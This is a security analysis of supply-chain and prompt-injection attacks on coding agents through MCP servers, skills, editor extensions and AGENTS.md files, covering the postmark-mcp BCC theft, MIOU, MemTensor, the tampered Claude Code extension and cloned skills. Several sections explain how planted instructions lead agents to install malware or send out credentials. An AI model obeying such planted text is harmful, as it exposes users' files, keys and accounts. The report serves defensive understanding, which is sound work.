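The protocol's documentation, as the NSA quotes it, states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true of some of them, because a protocol defines the messages that programs exchange and can't control how a model interprets a sentence or whether a dialog hides half the text. But a standard could require any application that claims to follow it to ask the user again when a tool's definition changes, and testers could check whether it does.

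The current MCP specification requires servers to control access and sanitise their output, so a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, goes too far in claiming that the specification contains no binding security requirements. These requirements do little against a malicious server, though, because its author can ignore them. Requirements for applications would be more effective, but the two measures that matter most here, asking the user before a call and showing its parameters, are still only recommendations.

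The version of 28 July 2026 changed several things around the edges of the problem:

- Tool lists. A server may no longer give different lists to different connections, although it may still vary them according to the user's permissions. Lists may also change over time, as the one in the WhatsApp rug pull did.
- Stored copies. An application that keeps a copy of a tool list, as the release candidate from Model Context Protocol (2026) allows, can go on using the old definitions until the copy expires. But the server sets the expiry, and the next copy may be different.
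- Notices of changes. A server should announce a changed list to applications that have subscribed to such notices. The specification does not require the application to tell the user.
- Context from other servers. Model Context Protocol deprecated an option for including other servers' context when a server requests text from the application's model. This limits what a server can learn, but not what it can add to the context.
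- Tool names. Requests to remote servers now carry the name of the tool in a separate header, so an organisation's gateway can block particular tools without reading the whole message, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). The header doesn't include the description, and local servers that use the stdio transport don't have it.

None of these changes separates one server's text from another's once both are in the model's context. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* concludes that the new version moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and the companies that run MCP services.

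The protocol is therefore to blame for some of the attacks but not others. Stricter rules could prevent unannounced changes to a tool's definition and require applications to show users each call in full. Shadowing is harder to prevent. An application could give the model only one server's tools at a time, but people use MCP largely to combine services, and this would stop them from doing so within a single task. No change to the protocol would make a model ignore a hostile sentence in an accurate result.

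Separating the text would also not be enough to isolate two servers on one computer, because both run under the user's account. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a WhatsApp MCP server whose background program accepted requests on the loopback address without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555* explains that any other MCP server running under the same account could use that program to send WhatsApp messages and attach the user's files. A malicious server could therefore have taken those files without giving the model any instructions. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw.

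## MCP servers whose own code steals data

A local MCP server is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can copy files and send them out without deceiving any model. It can do this in the background while answering every request correctly, whether the model runs on the user's computer or in a data centre.

Some malicious MCP servers have copied the data users give them for their normal job, such as the messages an email server sends. Others have used that job as a pretext to search the machine for passwords. A sandbox can block access to files a server doesn't need, but an email server needs access to the messages it sends.

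### An email server with one extra line of code

Postmark is a service that software uses to send email, such as password resets and receipts. The company developed an MCP server for it and put the code on GitHub. In September 2025 someone else copied that code and uploaded it, under the same name, to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not published its own server on npm, so a developer who looked for "postmark-mcp" there would have found only the copy.

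The first 15 versions worked as promised. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that BCCed every outgoing email to an extra address, hidden from the other recipients. The address was on a domain that seemed to belong to another of the package author's projects. The public OSV database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

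The server added the extra recipient after the model had supplied the original recipient and the text and the agent had passed them on. Any approval dialog would have shown those details accurately, but not the extra recipient. In Invariant Labs' shadowing demonstration, by contrast, a careful user could have found the wrong recipient in the tool call. The malicious server's tool description didn't have to change, so a warning about changed definitions would not have appeared. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the line as telling agents to add the copy, which wrongly suggests that the model took part.

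A network rule would have done little to stop the theft, because the emails went to Postmark as usual and Postmark delivered the extra copies. Koi and Postmark both advised users to check Postmark's record of sent messages, which contained the evidence.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed. When Koi contacted the author, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed could keep sending emails to him. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

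Postmark has since made its official server easier to recognise. From version 2.0.0, Postmark can identify the server's traffic in its logs, and version 2.1.0 also passes on the name and version of the connecting application. This helps a customer notice emails sent by another program, though an impostor who copied the official code could presumably copy the identification too.

### Downloads and known victims of postmark-mcp

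Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that thousands of emails were stolen. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, that these represented about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and none of the assumptions comes from data about actual users.

The estimate looks high because the package was available so briefly. A timeline from the security company Snyk dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. By 25 September the package was gone from npm. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September and gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The weekly figure therefore covers roughly one week and is not a steady rate, and the theft could have gone on for about eight days before the package was gone. The package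 was legitimate for about two days before it turned malicious, whereas Koi describes tools that stay legitimate for months.

Some of the 1,643 downloads were of harmless versions, and one developer can account for several. Automated systems also download newly published packages, and this author published many versions in quick succession. But a single installation on a company's server could have exposed emails the company sent to thousands of customers. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim or says how many emails the author received.

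Anyone who ran version 1.0.16 or later should still assume that the emails it sent were copied. Koi recommends replacing every password or key in those emails. The server also needed a Postmark access token to send email, so it makes sense to replace that too, although nobody has reported that the author took it.

### The fake exchange tools of MIOU

On 26 November 2026 the application-security company Apiiro described a campaign, which it calls MIOU, that took data from the machine itself. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), two MCP servers on GitHub posed as tools for checking a trader's points and eligibility on Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards giveaways.

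A victim had to copy one of these servers to a Windows computer and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, a hidden task started with it. In Apiiro's isolated test, this task fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds after the first start and about 7 seconds after the second. The agent had not yet called any tool, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. Running Cline with a local model through Ollama would not have protected the victim.

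The server installed two pieces of malware. One was Beretta, a credential stealer that no earlier report had named. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), it targets about 200 browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other applications, including a password manager and several chat programs. The other piece of malware monitored the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers, so a payment would go to them unless the user noticed the change.

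Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, not counting transfers between the attackers' own wallets, which Apiiro left out. The first payments arrived in February. The total does not measure what victims lost, because it excludes anything the attackers gained from passwords and wallet keys. Apiiro also found three other wallets that were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover the fees, which it takes as a sign that the attackers held the keys. It did not publish a count of victims.

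It is also unclear how much of the money came through MCP servers. Apiiro found 36 live repositories belonging to MIOU, and only two contained MCP servers. The rest included trading bots and wallet tools, so all of the $49,900 could have come from people who had never used an agent.

The operation made its repositories look popular and well maintained, which would have reassured anyone who judged a server by its stars and recent activity. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make on GitHub, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 seemed to come from a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code.

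The attackers distributed everything through GitHub, so scanners that check npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI, never examined it. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November, but according to ThreatRoundup the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

The Model Context Protocol documentation requires one safeguard that applies before a local server's code runs. An application that offers one-click setup of a local server must first show the full command, warn that it will run code on the user's machine and get the user's approval. This lets the user stop an unexpected program. It would have helped less against MIOU, whose victims had deliberately chosen the server and had no reason to distrust the command that started it. A sandbox around the server's process could have blocked its access to browsers and wallets even if the user trusted it.

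### Other hostile servers

Attackers had used both package collections and GitHub for similar servers before. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes three Python packages with about 1,600 downloads in total. Each contained the same code, which connected to an outside computer and let whoever controlled it run commands on the user's machine. The documentation, which was in Chinese, stated that the server ran system commands and connected to a particular address when it started. Korolevski suspects that this openness was meant to disguise malicious intent. A user who read the documentation could have found the warning sign without examining the code.

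The security company Straiker found an altered copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, which records health data. The copy installed malware that stole credentials. The attackers had built a network of fake GitHub accounts around it and got it listed in legitimate MCP registries, the directories where people look for servers. Straiker writes that the listing exposed thousands of developers and users, meaning people who could have come across the server, not people who installed it.

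A much larger operation, which the security company Island calls FakeGit, used the same malware loader, SmartLoader. Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. These fake servers and skills appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues.

FakeGit's repositories recorded more than 14 million downloads, but that total is not a count of victims, and it covers the whole operation, most of which had nothing to do with MCP. Island also describes "AgentBaiting", a technique aimed at agents that search for new capabilities themselves. The choice of model could matter there, because the model may help select what to install, but its judgement is no longer relevant once the program runs.

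### The dispute over starting programs

The servers described so far contained hostile code. Researchers and Anthropic also disagree about applications that contain no hostile code but let an outsider start any program they choose.

An application that uses the stdio transport starts each local server with a command, which consists of a program's name and its options. Anthropic's official MCP libraries run the command they receive without checking that the program is an MCP server. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX Security asked Anthropic to restrict what the libraries can start, for example to a list of approved commands. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the architecture, called the behaviour expected and said that developers are responsible for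 checking input.

The danger depends on who controls the command. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds the GitHub server to her agent's settings. She can already run any program on her laptop, so the library doesn't let her do anything new. The program she chooses may be hostile, as the MIOU servers were, but the risk would be the same if she started it from a terminal.

Now suppose her company's office server runs a web application for building agents, with a form for adding MCP servers. If the form accepts any command and requires no login, anyone who can reach the page can run programs on the server, even if no user makes a mistake. Six of the ten vulnerabilities that OX lists involve a product's own interface in this way, and most of those six don't require the attacker to log in.

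Planted text can also reach the launch settings through an agent. OX lists a flaw in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, that let a prompt injection run code on the user's machine without any action by the user. The attack first deceives a model and then runs a hostile program, combining two problems that are otherwise separate. A model that better resists prompt injection might prevent the first step. OX also names Cursor in its summary of such attacks, but states in its FAQ that Windsurf was the only editor where the attack needed no user interaction.

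The Model Context Protocol documentation is closer to Anthropic's position. It says the stdio transport "is not inherently vulnerable", but warns about setups where a separate proxy program starts servers on request. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a web page and steals the proxy's token could start any program with the user's rights. The documentation recommends sandboxing the programs a proxy starts and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

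Anthropic is right that the transport is meant to start a chosen program, and that only the application knows where a command came from. But if many developers make the same mistake, safer libraries could prevent some of the damage. Anthropic's own MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, had a related flaw. The NSA reports that before version 0.14.1, it accepted unverified input that let attackers run code. This weakens the argument for leaving responsibility to each developer.

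OX's proposal would not solve everything either. One of its ten cases concerns Upsonic, a product that already had a list of permitted commands. The researchers bypassed the list by passing options to a permitted program that can download and run other software. An approved list therefore has to restrict a program's options as well as its name. Such a list also wouldn't stop a user from approving a hostile server.

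Anthropic revised its security policy for MCP after the report, but OX said the change "didn't fix anything", as quoted in mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*. OX advises people who run the affected products to keep them off the public internet and to let outside input determine the command only by choosing among commands approved in advance.

### How many systems the stdio problem affects

OX's headline figures measure different things, and only some of them come from systems that the researchers examined.

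| Figure | What it describes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 live platforms | Systems on which OX ran commands | Demonstrated |
| 10 listed vulnerabilities | Flaws in named products, three of them patched at publication | Reported to the developers |
| More than 7,000 servers | Systems that anyone on the internet could reach | Observed, but being reachable does not make a system exploitable |
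| More than 150 million downloads | Downloads across the software supply chain that OX considers affected | A count that includes repeated and automated downloads |
| Up to 200,000 instances | Estimated total of vulnerable installations | Extrapolated |

The publicly reachable servers are 3.5% of the 200,000. According to mcp.directory, OX's figures also include implied private deployments, which outsiders can't inspect. Some may be easier to attack than the public ones because their owners assume nobody can reach them. Others may run on a laptop where only the owner can change the settings, and counting those as vulnerable would mistake the intended use of stdio for the flaw.

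The ten listed vulnerabilities and six platforms are enough to show that the mistake is common and serious. OX sells products that detect this mistake, and it describes its own tests, not thefts by criminals. Anyone running one of the named products should update it or restrict access to it, whether the true total is 7,000 or 200,000.

### Choosing between a local and a remote server

The NSA's May 2026 guidance advises organisations to "always prefer a local instance of MCP server" when processing private data. The MCP documentation warns that local servers may have direct access to the user's system and are attractive targets. Both documents are right because they concern data theft by different people.

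Running the server locally guards against a remote operator. Every tool call to a remote server sends its parameters to someone else's computer, where the operator can read or store them and an attacker may steal them. The MCP documentation addresses a different risk, which comes from the author of the server's code. Hostile code can misuse whatever the application sends it wherever it runs, but it can open files on the user's disk only if it runs locally.

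| | Local server on the user's machine | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| What hostile code can reach | Files, keys and networks open to the user's account | Tool calls, and any accounts for which it holds tokens |
| Who receives data in normal use | Any outside service the server contacts | The operator, and any outside service the server contacts |
| When the code can change | When the user or an automatic update installs a new version | Whenever the operator changes it |

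A remote MCP server can put its users at risk even when its operator is honest, as happened at Mittwald, a German web host. Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker found a flaw in the server and read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need customers' passwords. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects, which is a count of actual victims, unlike most figures for hostile packages. Customers could not have prevented this by checking software on their own machines.

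Some remote servers also have less dependable operators than a web host. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that some of the 15,465 publicly indexed MCP servers OX examined used expired domains, while others connected through consumer tunnels, which make a program on a private computer available over the internet. A stranger can register an expired domain and receive whatever applications still send there, as researchers did with the expired domain on Salesforce's list.

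Whether a local server is safer therefore depends on where the data already is and who wrote the code. GitHub already stores the developer's repositories, so using GitHub's own remote server would not give them to a new company. If she used a local GitHub server by an unknown author, she would have to trust another person, whose code could access the rest of her laptop. For a database of client records that exists only on her machine, a remote server would send records to an outsider, so a local server with code she can check is the better choice.

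Where an MCP server runs makes little difference if it steals only the data it handles for its normal job. The fake Postmark server could have copied every email just as easily if it had run on a remote computer.

The NSA does not recommend running just any MCP server locally. It tells organisations that review code to apply their strictest standard to MCP servers, and to deny each server access to files and internal networks it doesn't need. It also recommends a filtering proxy that lets the server contact only specified outside addresses. These measures are consistent with the MCP documentation, which recommends that applications start local servers in a sandbox with few privileges.

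The documentation also advises developers of local servers to use stdio, which limits access to the application that started the server. If a server accepts network connections, the documentation says it should require a token or something similar. Otherwise, other programs on the machine could use it, as with the WhatsApp server that had no password. Neither measure protects the user from a server whose own code steals data.

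The two documents also use "local" differently. In the MCP documentation, a local server runs on the user's own machine. The NSA suggests that organisations run servers themselves for internal use, which could mean on a separate computer in the office. That arrangement keeps private data away from an outside operator and the server's code away from the files on each developer's laptop. But one machine may then hold access tokens for many employees, so the organisation has to protect it as carefully as Mittwald's customers expected Mittwald to protect theirs.

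## Libraries, extensions, skills and instruction files

Besides MCP servers, developers give agents other add-ons, including libraries that provide memory, extensions that put the agent inside a code editor, command-line tools, and skills and text files that tell it how to work. Attackers can use any of these for a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install. They either imitate a package or extension, or compromise the real one or its publisher. Some add-ons are programs that can steal data as soon as they run. Others are only text, so an attack through them works only if the model follows the malicious instructions.

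### What each add-on can do, and when

| Add-on | When hostile content takes effect | Does the attack need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Library | During installation, if it has an install script, or when a program imports it | No |
| Command-line tool | During installation, or when the user or an agent starts it | No |
| Editor extension | When the editor loads it | No |
| Skill | When the agent loads its instructions or runs a bundled script | Yes for the instructions, but not for a script that is already running |
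| Instruction file | When the agent starts in the folder that contains it | Yes |

A library is code that other programs use. Collections such as npm let a library's author include a script that runs during installation, so a hostile library can run code before any program uses it. Without such a script, the library's code runs when a program imports (loads) it. Many command-line tools come from the same collections and can also have install scripts.

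An editor extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that a hostile extension can therefore reach local files and source code as soon as the editor loads it.

Skills often contain scripts as well as instructions. Levi, who analysed malicious skills on the ClawdHub marketplace, explains that the agent loads a skill's instruction file directly into the context, where it becomes part of the agent's operating instructions. An attacker can deceive the model with that text, put hostile code in the scripts, or use the text to get the agent to run a hostile script.

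An instruction file is a text file in a project folder and contains no program. Developers might use it to explain how to test the project or which coding style to follow. The most common format is AGENTS.md, which Codex, Cursor and other agents read when they start. According to the German report *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (KIberblick, 2026), Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if the folder has no CLAUDE.md.

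Depending on the agent, a "plugin" may contain program code, skills or both, so a user can't tell from the name whether it works only if the model follows its instructions.

Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that looked like plain configuration, in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Code editors process this type of file when a user opens the project, and this one was written to download and run an outsider's code. Antivirus programs failed to flag it for several days. The file belongs with the programs in the table because the editor processed it without using a model.

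### The MemTensor packages

In September 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. The packages were an OpenClaw plugin on npm and MemoryOS, a Python library on PyPI. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by The Hacker News, the attackers exploited MemTensor's release pipelines on GitHub and obtained its publishing tokens.

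A release pipeline is a series of automated jobs that build a new version of a package and upload it. To upload the package, the pipeline needs a token that npm or PyPI accepts as proof of the publisher's identity. Anyone who obtains that token can publish under the same name. Users of postmark-mcp could have found out that Postmark had not published it. Checking the publisher would not have helped MemTensor's users, because the malicious versions came from the right account.

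The affected versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the npm plugin and 2.0.34 of the Python library. All of them installed the same credential stealer, which could run on Windows, Linux and macOS. The Python library ran it as soon as a program imported the library's main module. The npm plugin ran it whenever the agent recalled something from memory and at startup of the gateway, OpenClaw's central background program.

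Agents retrieve stored memories while preparing an answer, so an ordinary question could trigger the theft. The plugin's own code started the malware, so the choice of model made no difference.

The malware looked for Amazon cloud keys, GitHub and GitLab access tokens, npm and PyPI publishing tokens, and keys for other services, and sent what it found to a domain the attackers controlled. The publishing tokens are especially useful because a thief could use them to compromise the victims' own packages in the same way.

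The npm plugin also passed the user's prompt to the malware. ClawBeat lists only credentials among the stolen data, so it is unclear whether any prompts left the machine. Even so, anyone who had chosen a local model to keep prompts private would have exposed them to the malware. ClawBeat does not report the number of victims.

### A command-line tool with an extra install script

The coding agent Cline had a milder incident of the same type. Cline reports that someone used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline states that no malicious code reached anyone. Within about eight hours, the company published a corrected version and revoked the token. Its editor extensions were not affected.

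The script ran during installation, before the user could start Cline or choose a model. It could just as easily have installed a credential stealer. Examining the tool itself would have revealed nothing, because the tool was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. To detect the script, a user would have had to check the package's list of scripts or notice a second agent on the machine.

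### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Heaton (2026) notes in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that developers were using the official extension from their editor's official marketplace, and that editors update extensions in the background without asking for approval.

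Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack through several steps:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, most of them from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor was permitted to use them for training models.
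3. A small number of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. With these the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses for its own work.
4. Data from Cursor's internal systems included another credential, which let the attacker place the tampered extension on the marketplace's cache.

A cache keeps copies of files so a service doesn't have to fetch them from the source each time. Here the source was Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions. The attacker changed only Cursor's copies, so anyone who inspected the extension on Open VSX would have found it clean.

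### Which marketplaces served it

Early accounts disagreed about where the malicious version came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that it had appeared on Open VSX and speculated that an Anthropic employee's account might have been involved, but acknowledged that the origin of the copy it examined was not established. Hall, whose company Phorion discovered the backdoor, wrote that the version had also disappeared from npm and Microsoft's marketplace, which could suggest that those were affected too.

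Cursor later stated that Open VSX never had the malware, that Anthropic did not publish the tampered copies, and that the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. An Anthropic engineer, whom Heaton quotes from The Register, likewise said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish the tampered copies. Microsoft found that they had never been on its marketplace or on npm.

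Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and the company later added 2.1.312. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Code-Erweiterung in Cursor mit Backdoor* (2026), the other distribution channels went straight from 2.1.312 to 2.1.314. There is therefore also a genuine 2.1.312, and a developer who finds that version has to know where the copy came from to tell whether it is genuine.

### What the extension did

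The hostile code ran when the editor loaded the extension, before the extension's normal start-up, so the user didn't have to open a conversation with Claude. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code collected details such as the user's name, the machine's name and public internet address, the email address set up for Git, and the names of environment variables. OpenSourceMalware found that the code picked out up to 40 variables whose names suggested they held keys or passwords, but did not send their values. The names can still show an attacker which services a developer uses.

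The code also tried to give the attacker a way to log in. It added the attacker's SSH key to the keys the machine accepts, tried to turn on remote login, and opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to get back in.

On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights. Hall also found a bug in the Mac version. The code checked whether remote login was off, received an error about missing rights, and carried on as if the service were already on. But the attacker's key would have worked on the machine of a developer who had already turned on remote login.

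Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline and told affected users to replace any credentials accessible from their machines. It also warned that removing the extension might not be enough, since the malware installed separate scripts that kept running.

Cursor's figure of 5,000 affected users is an upper limit. It counts people who requested the particular cached versions that day, and Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) stresses that this is potential reach, not confirmed compromises. But even one installation can be expensive. Snyk links the theft of about $500,000 in cryptocurrency from one developer to an earlier malicious extension in Cursor, which was advertised as supporting the Solidity programming language.

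A local model could have helped at the start of the attack, when the attacker stole session records that a cloud service had stored. A session that stays on the developer's machine leaves no such record with a provider, so the developer's credentials cannot be stolen from there. But a local model would not have protected anyone who received the tampered extension, because the attacker planted it using someone else's credentials.

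### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Attacks through skills can depend on the model in a way that the MemTensor and Cursor attacks did not. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but the attackers changed them after they had been downloaded a good number of times.

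The new versions told agents to collect data such as SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, access tokens and configuration files, package it with details of the machine, and send it out. Someone who read the skill carefully on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong. The rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration used the same trick.

TechRadar calls the addition malicious code but describes it as instructions to the agent, so it is unclear how much of the theft the model had to carry out. If the agent had to find and package the files itself, a model could have refused, and a weak one might have failed to complete so many steps. If a bundled script did the work, the model only had to start it. About 30% of the dangerous skills Zenity identified went further and used Claude Code or OpenClaw to put malware on the machine.

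Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified. People who had already installed them still have to delete their own copies.

### What the install counts measure

Zenity reported more than 1.7 million installs for one family of skills. The figure counts every install of every skill in the family, so a developer who put three of them on two computers would count six times. As with the postmark-mcp downloads, some installs presumably date from when the skills were still harmless, and it is unclear how many of those copies later received the malicious version. Zenity could not say how many people lost data.

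Other counts are much smaller. Levi describes nine malicious skills that one attacker published on ClawdHub, with about 6,880 downloads in total. In a February 2026 study summarised by HackerNoobTips, researchers from Quantstamp and three universities examined nearly 100,000 skills from two registries and confirmed that 157, or about one in 640, were built to compromise their users.

The study's ratio is a share of the available skills, not a measure of a user's risk, because people install popular skills far more often than obscure ones. Attackers benefit from that popularity when they clone a popular skill. A scan also checks a skill only as it is on one day, so it would have passed the clones on skills.sh while they were still harmless. Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that somebody seemed to be holding for later use, and a scan of their contents could not have found anything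 wrong either.

### Fake Claude Code skills and plugins

In late November 2026 another campaign used fake skills and plugins for Claude Code to steal passwords, GitHub credentials and other secrets from developers' computers. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026), which links to research by the company Air Security, gives no install count, so the campaign's size can't be compared with the one on skills.sh.

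Gizchina attributes the theft to the code behind the add-ons and notes that skills and plugins can run code on the developer's machine. If that explanation is right, a developer would have lost the same files with any model once that code was running. Gizchina recommends treating a skill like any other software installation. This is sensible even for a skill that consists only of text, because the agent that reads it may be able to open the password store.

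### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The hardest case to classify comes from Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which reported on 22 October 2026 that the company's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. Someone had started the agent in the user's Downloads folder, where a plain text file named AGENTS.md contained the instruction to install the package.

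The file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Near the end, it described the package as a tool to set up before starting the user's task. A developer who skimmed the file would probably have noticed nothing odd, because real instruction files often include such setup steps.

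The attack has four stages, and only one of them depends on the model:

1. The file reaches the Downloads folder. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file there without a click, with a name and contents of the page author's choosing.
2. The developer starts an agent in that folder, and the agent adds the file to the model's context as instructions for the job.
3. The model follows the text and requests the installation.
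4. The package's code runs with the developer's permissions.

Stage 3 is prompt injection, and stage 4 is ordinary malware. On the customer's machine, the monitoring software was able to intervene between the two stages because function-color was already known to be malicious. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for roughly two years, during which a list of known bad packages would not have included it. npm has since removed the package.

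Operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet, but this defence doesn't cover instruction files, because text files are normally harmless. An agent that follows the file's instructions gives it much of the power of a program. Training a model to distrust tool results might not help much either, because the agent presents the file as guidance from the project's owner. The altered chat template in the NemoClaw case had a similar advantage.

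### Forever Security's tests

The researchers ran the customer's unchanged file in an isolated virtual machine with OpenAI's Codex, the agent the file had been written for. Codex fetched and ran the real malicious package. VPNLab.io reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

Forever Security also reproduced the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, but the 90% figure applies only to Codex. These tests can't be used to rank the two agents, since the original file targeted one of them. Forever Security says that with either agent, an attacker could then run code on the machine or take over the user's account by stealing the agent's login token.

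Forever Security believes OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended, much like a browser that displays a phishing page. The comparison is fair, but browser makers also added warnings about dangerous sites. Agent makers could similarly have their programs ask before using an instruction file that came from the web, or ignore such files in the Downloads folder.

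How the file got onto the customer's machine is unknown, as David (2026) also notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Forever Security says in its article's subtitle that attackers are dropping such files from the web. Its experiment shows that they could, but in the one real case the file might have arrived another way, such as in an unpacked archive or from a colleague.

The company's figures on how many people are at risk need similar care. About half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but its customers are companies, so a single employee may be enough to put a firm in that half. Claude Code started more than 1,300 sessions there on customers' machines, but without the total number of sessions, that doesn't show how common the habit is. About a quarter of agent sessions opened a real browser, which matters because a page could then save the file while nobody was watching. KIberblick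 points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents and that all of these numbers come from the company itself. They describe how many people could be attacked this way and include only one attack, the one on the customer's machine.

### Where a different model could have helped

Using a local model instead of a cloud one would have changed nothing for users of MemTensor's packages, Cline's command-line tool or the tampered extension. It could have changed the result for the skills on skills.sh and the file in Downloads, but not necessarily for the better. An agent that uses a local model loads the same text, and Forever Security tested only Codex and Claude Code.

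The best evidence on how models judge such requests comes from a study summarised in guillermopower's *AI Coding Agents Cannot Tell Good Setup Instructions from Malicious Ones*. The researchers tested nine combinations of four coding agents and seven models on setup instructions containing various traps. The agents were very good at spotting misspelt package names, and caught them in all 270 runs where the misspelling was in a project's own list of required packages. They were much worse at spotting untrusted sources, and installed correctly named packages from untrusted registries.

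The proposed explanation is that models have memorised the correct names of well-known packages. If so, a small local model may catch fewer misspellings because it can store fewer names. Even a large model has little reason to suspect a package whose name is plausible and isn't a misspelling of another, such as function-color.

Using a weak model would not offer much protection either. The skills on skills.sh asked for a long series of actions, but even small models can usually run the single command that installs a package, and the package's code then carries out the remaining steps.

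The text can look harmless. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration with a GitHub project that appeared clean. While working on the developer's task, the agent hit an error and followed a documented setup step to fix it, which led to hostile code. eWeek also cites a test of 314 injection texts, in which the highest success rate for getting GitHub Copilot or Cursor to run malicious commands was 84%.

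## Checking tools and approving actions

A developer who adds a tool to an agent decides whether to install it, usually once, and then whether to allow particular actions, perhaps dozens of times a day. Careful approval can't make up for installing hostile code, because that code can run without approval. A well-chosen tool still needs limits on how it can be used, because a deceived model can misuse it.

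### Who published the tool

Checking the publisher shows whether a package comes from the company it appears to come from. This check can expose an impostor such as postmark-mcp, but not a release made with a stolen publishing token, as happened at MemTensor.

Some package collections also support provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and release pipeline that produced a package. A package that a thief uploads from another computer with a stolen token lacks this record, but an attacker who gets into the pipeline can produce a genuine one. In an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, the malicious packages carried valid attestations, and organisations that checked them "got a green light", according to Vishal Agarwal, quoted by ReversingLabs.

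A tool's presence in a public registry may mean little more than that someone submitted it. Removing a listing doesn't always remove the tool. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors.

Age and popularity are also unreliable guides. According to the NSA, many popular MCP servers no longer have maintainers, so flaws that researchers find may go unfixed. The agency recommends choosing supported projects and suggests that organisations keep an internal registry of servers, where a listing can mean that a colleague has reviewed the code.

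### What reading the code can settle

Source review can show what a program does if the reviewer reads the code that will run. A package on npm or PyPI may differ from the project on GitHub, so it is safer to inspect the downloaded package, including its install scripts, the only part that changed in the Cline incident.

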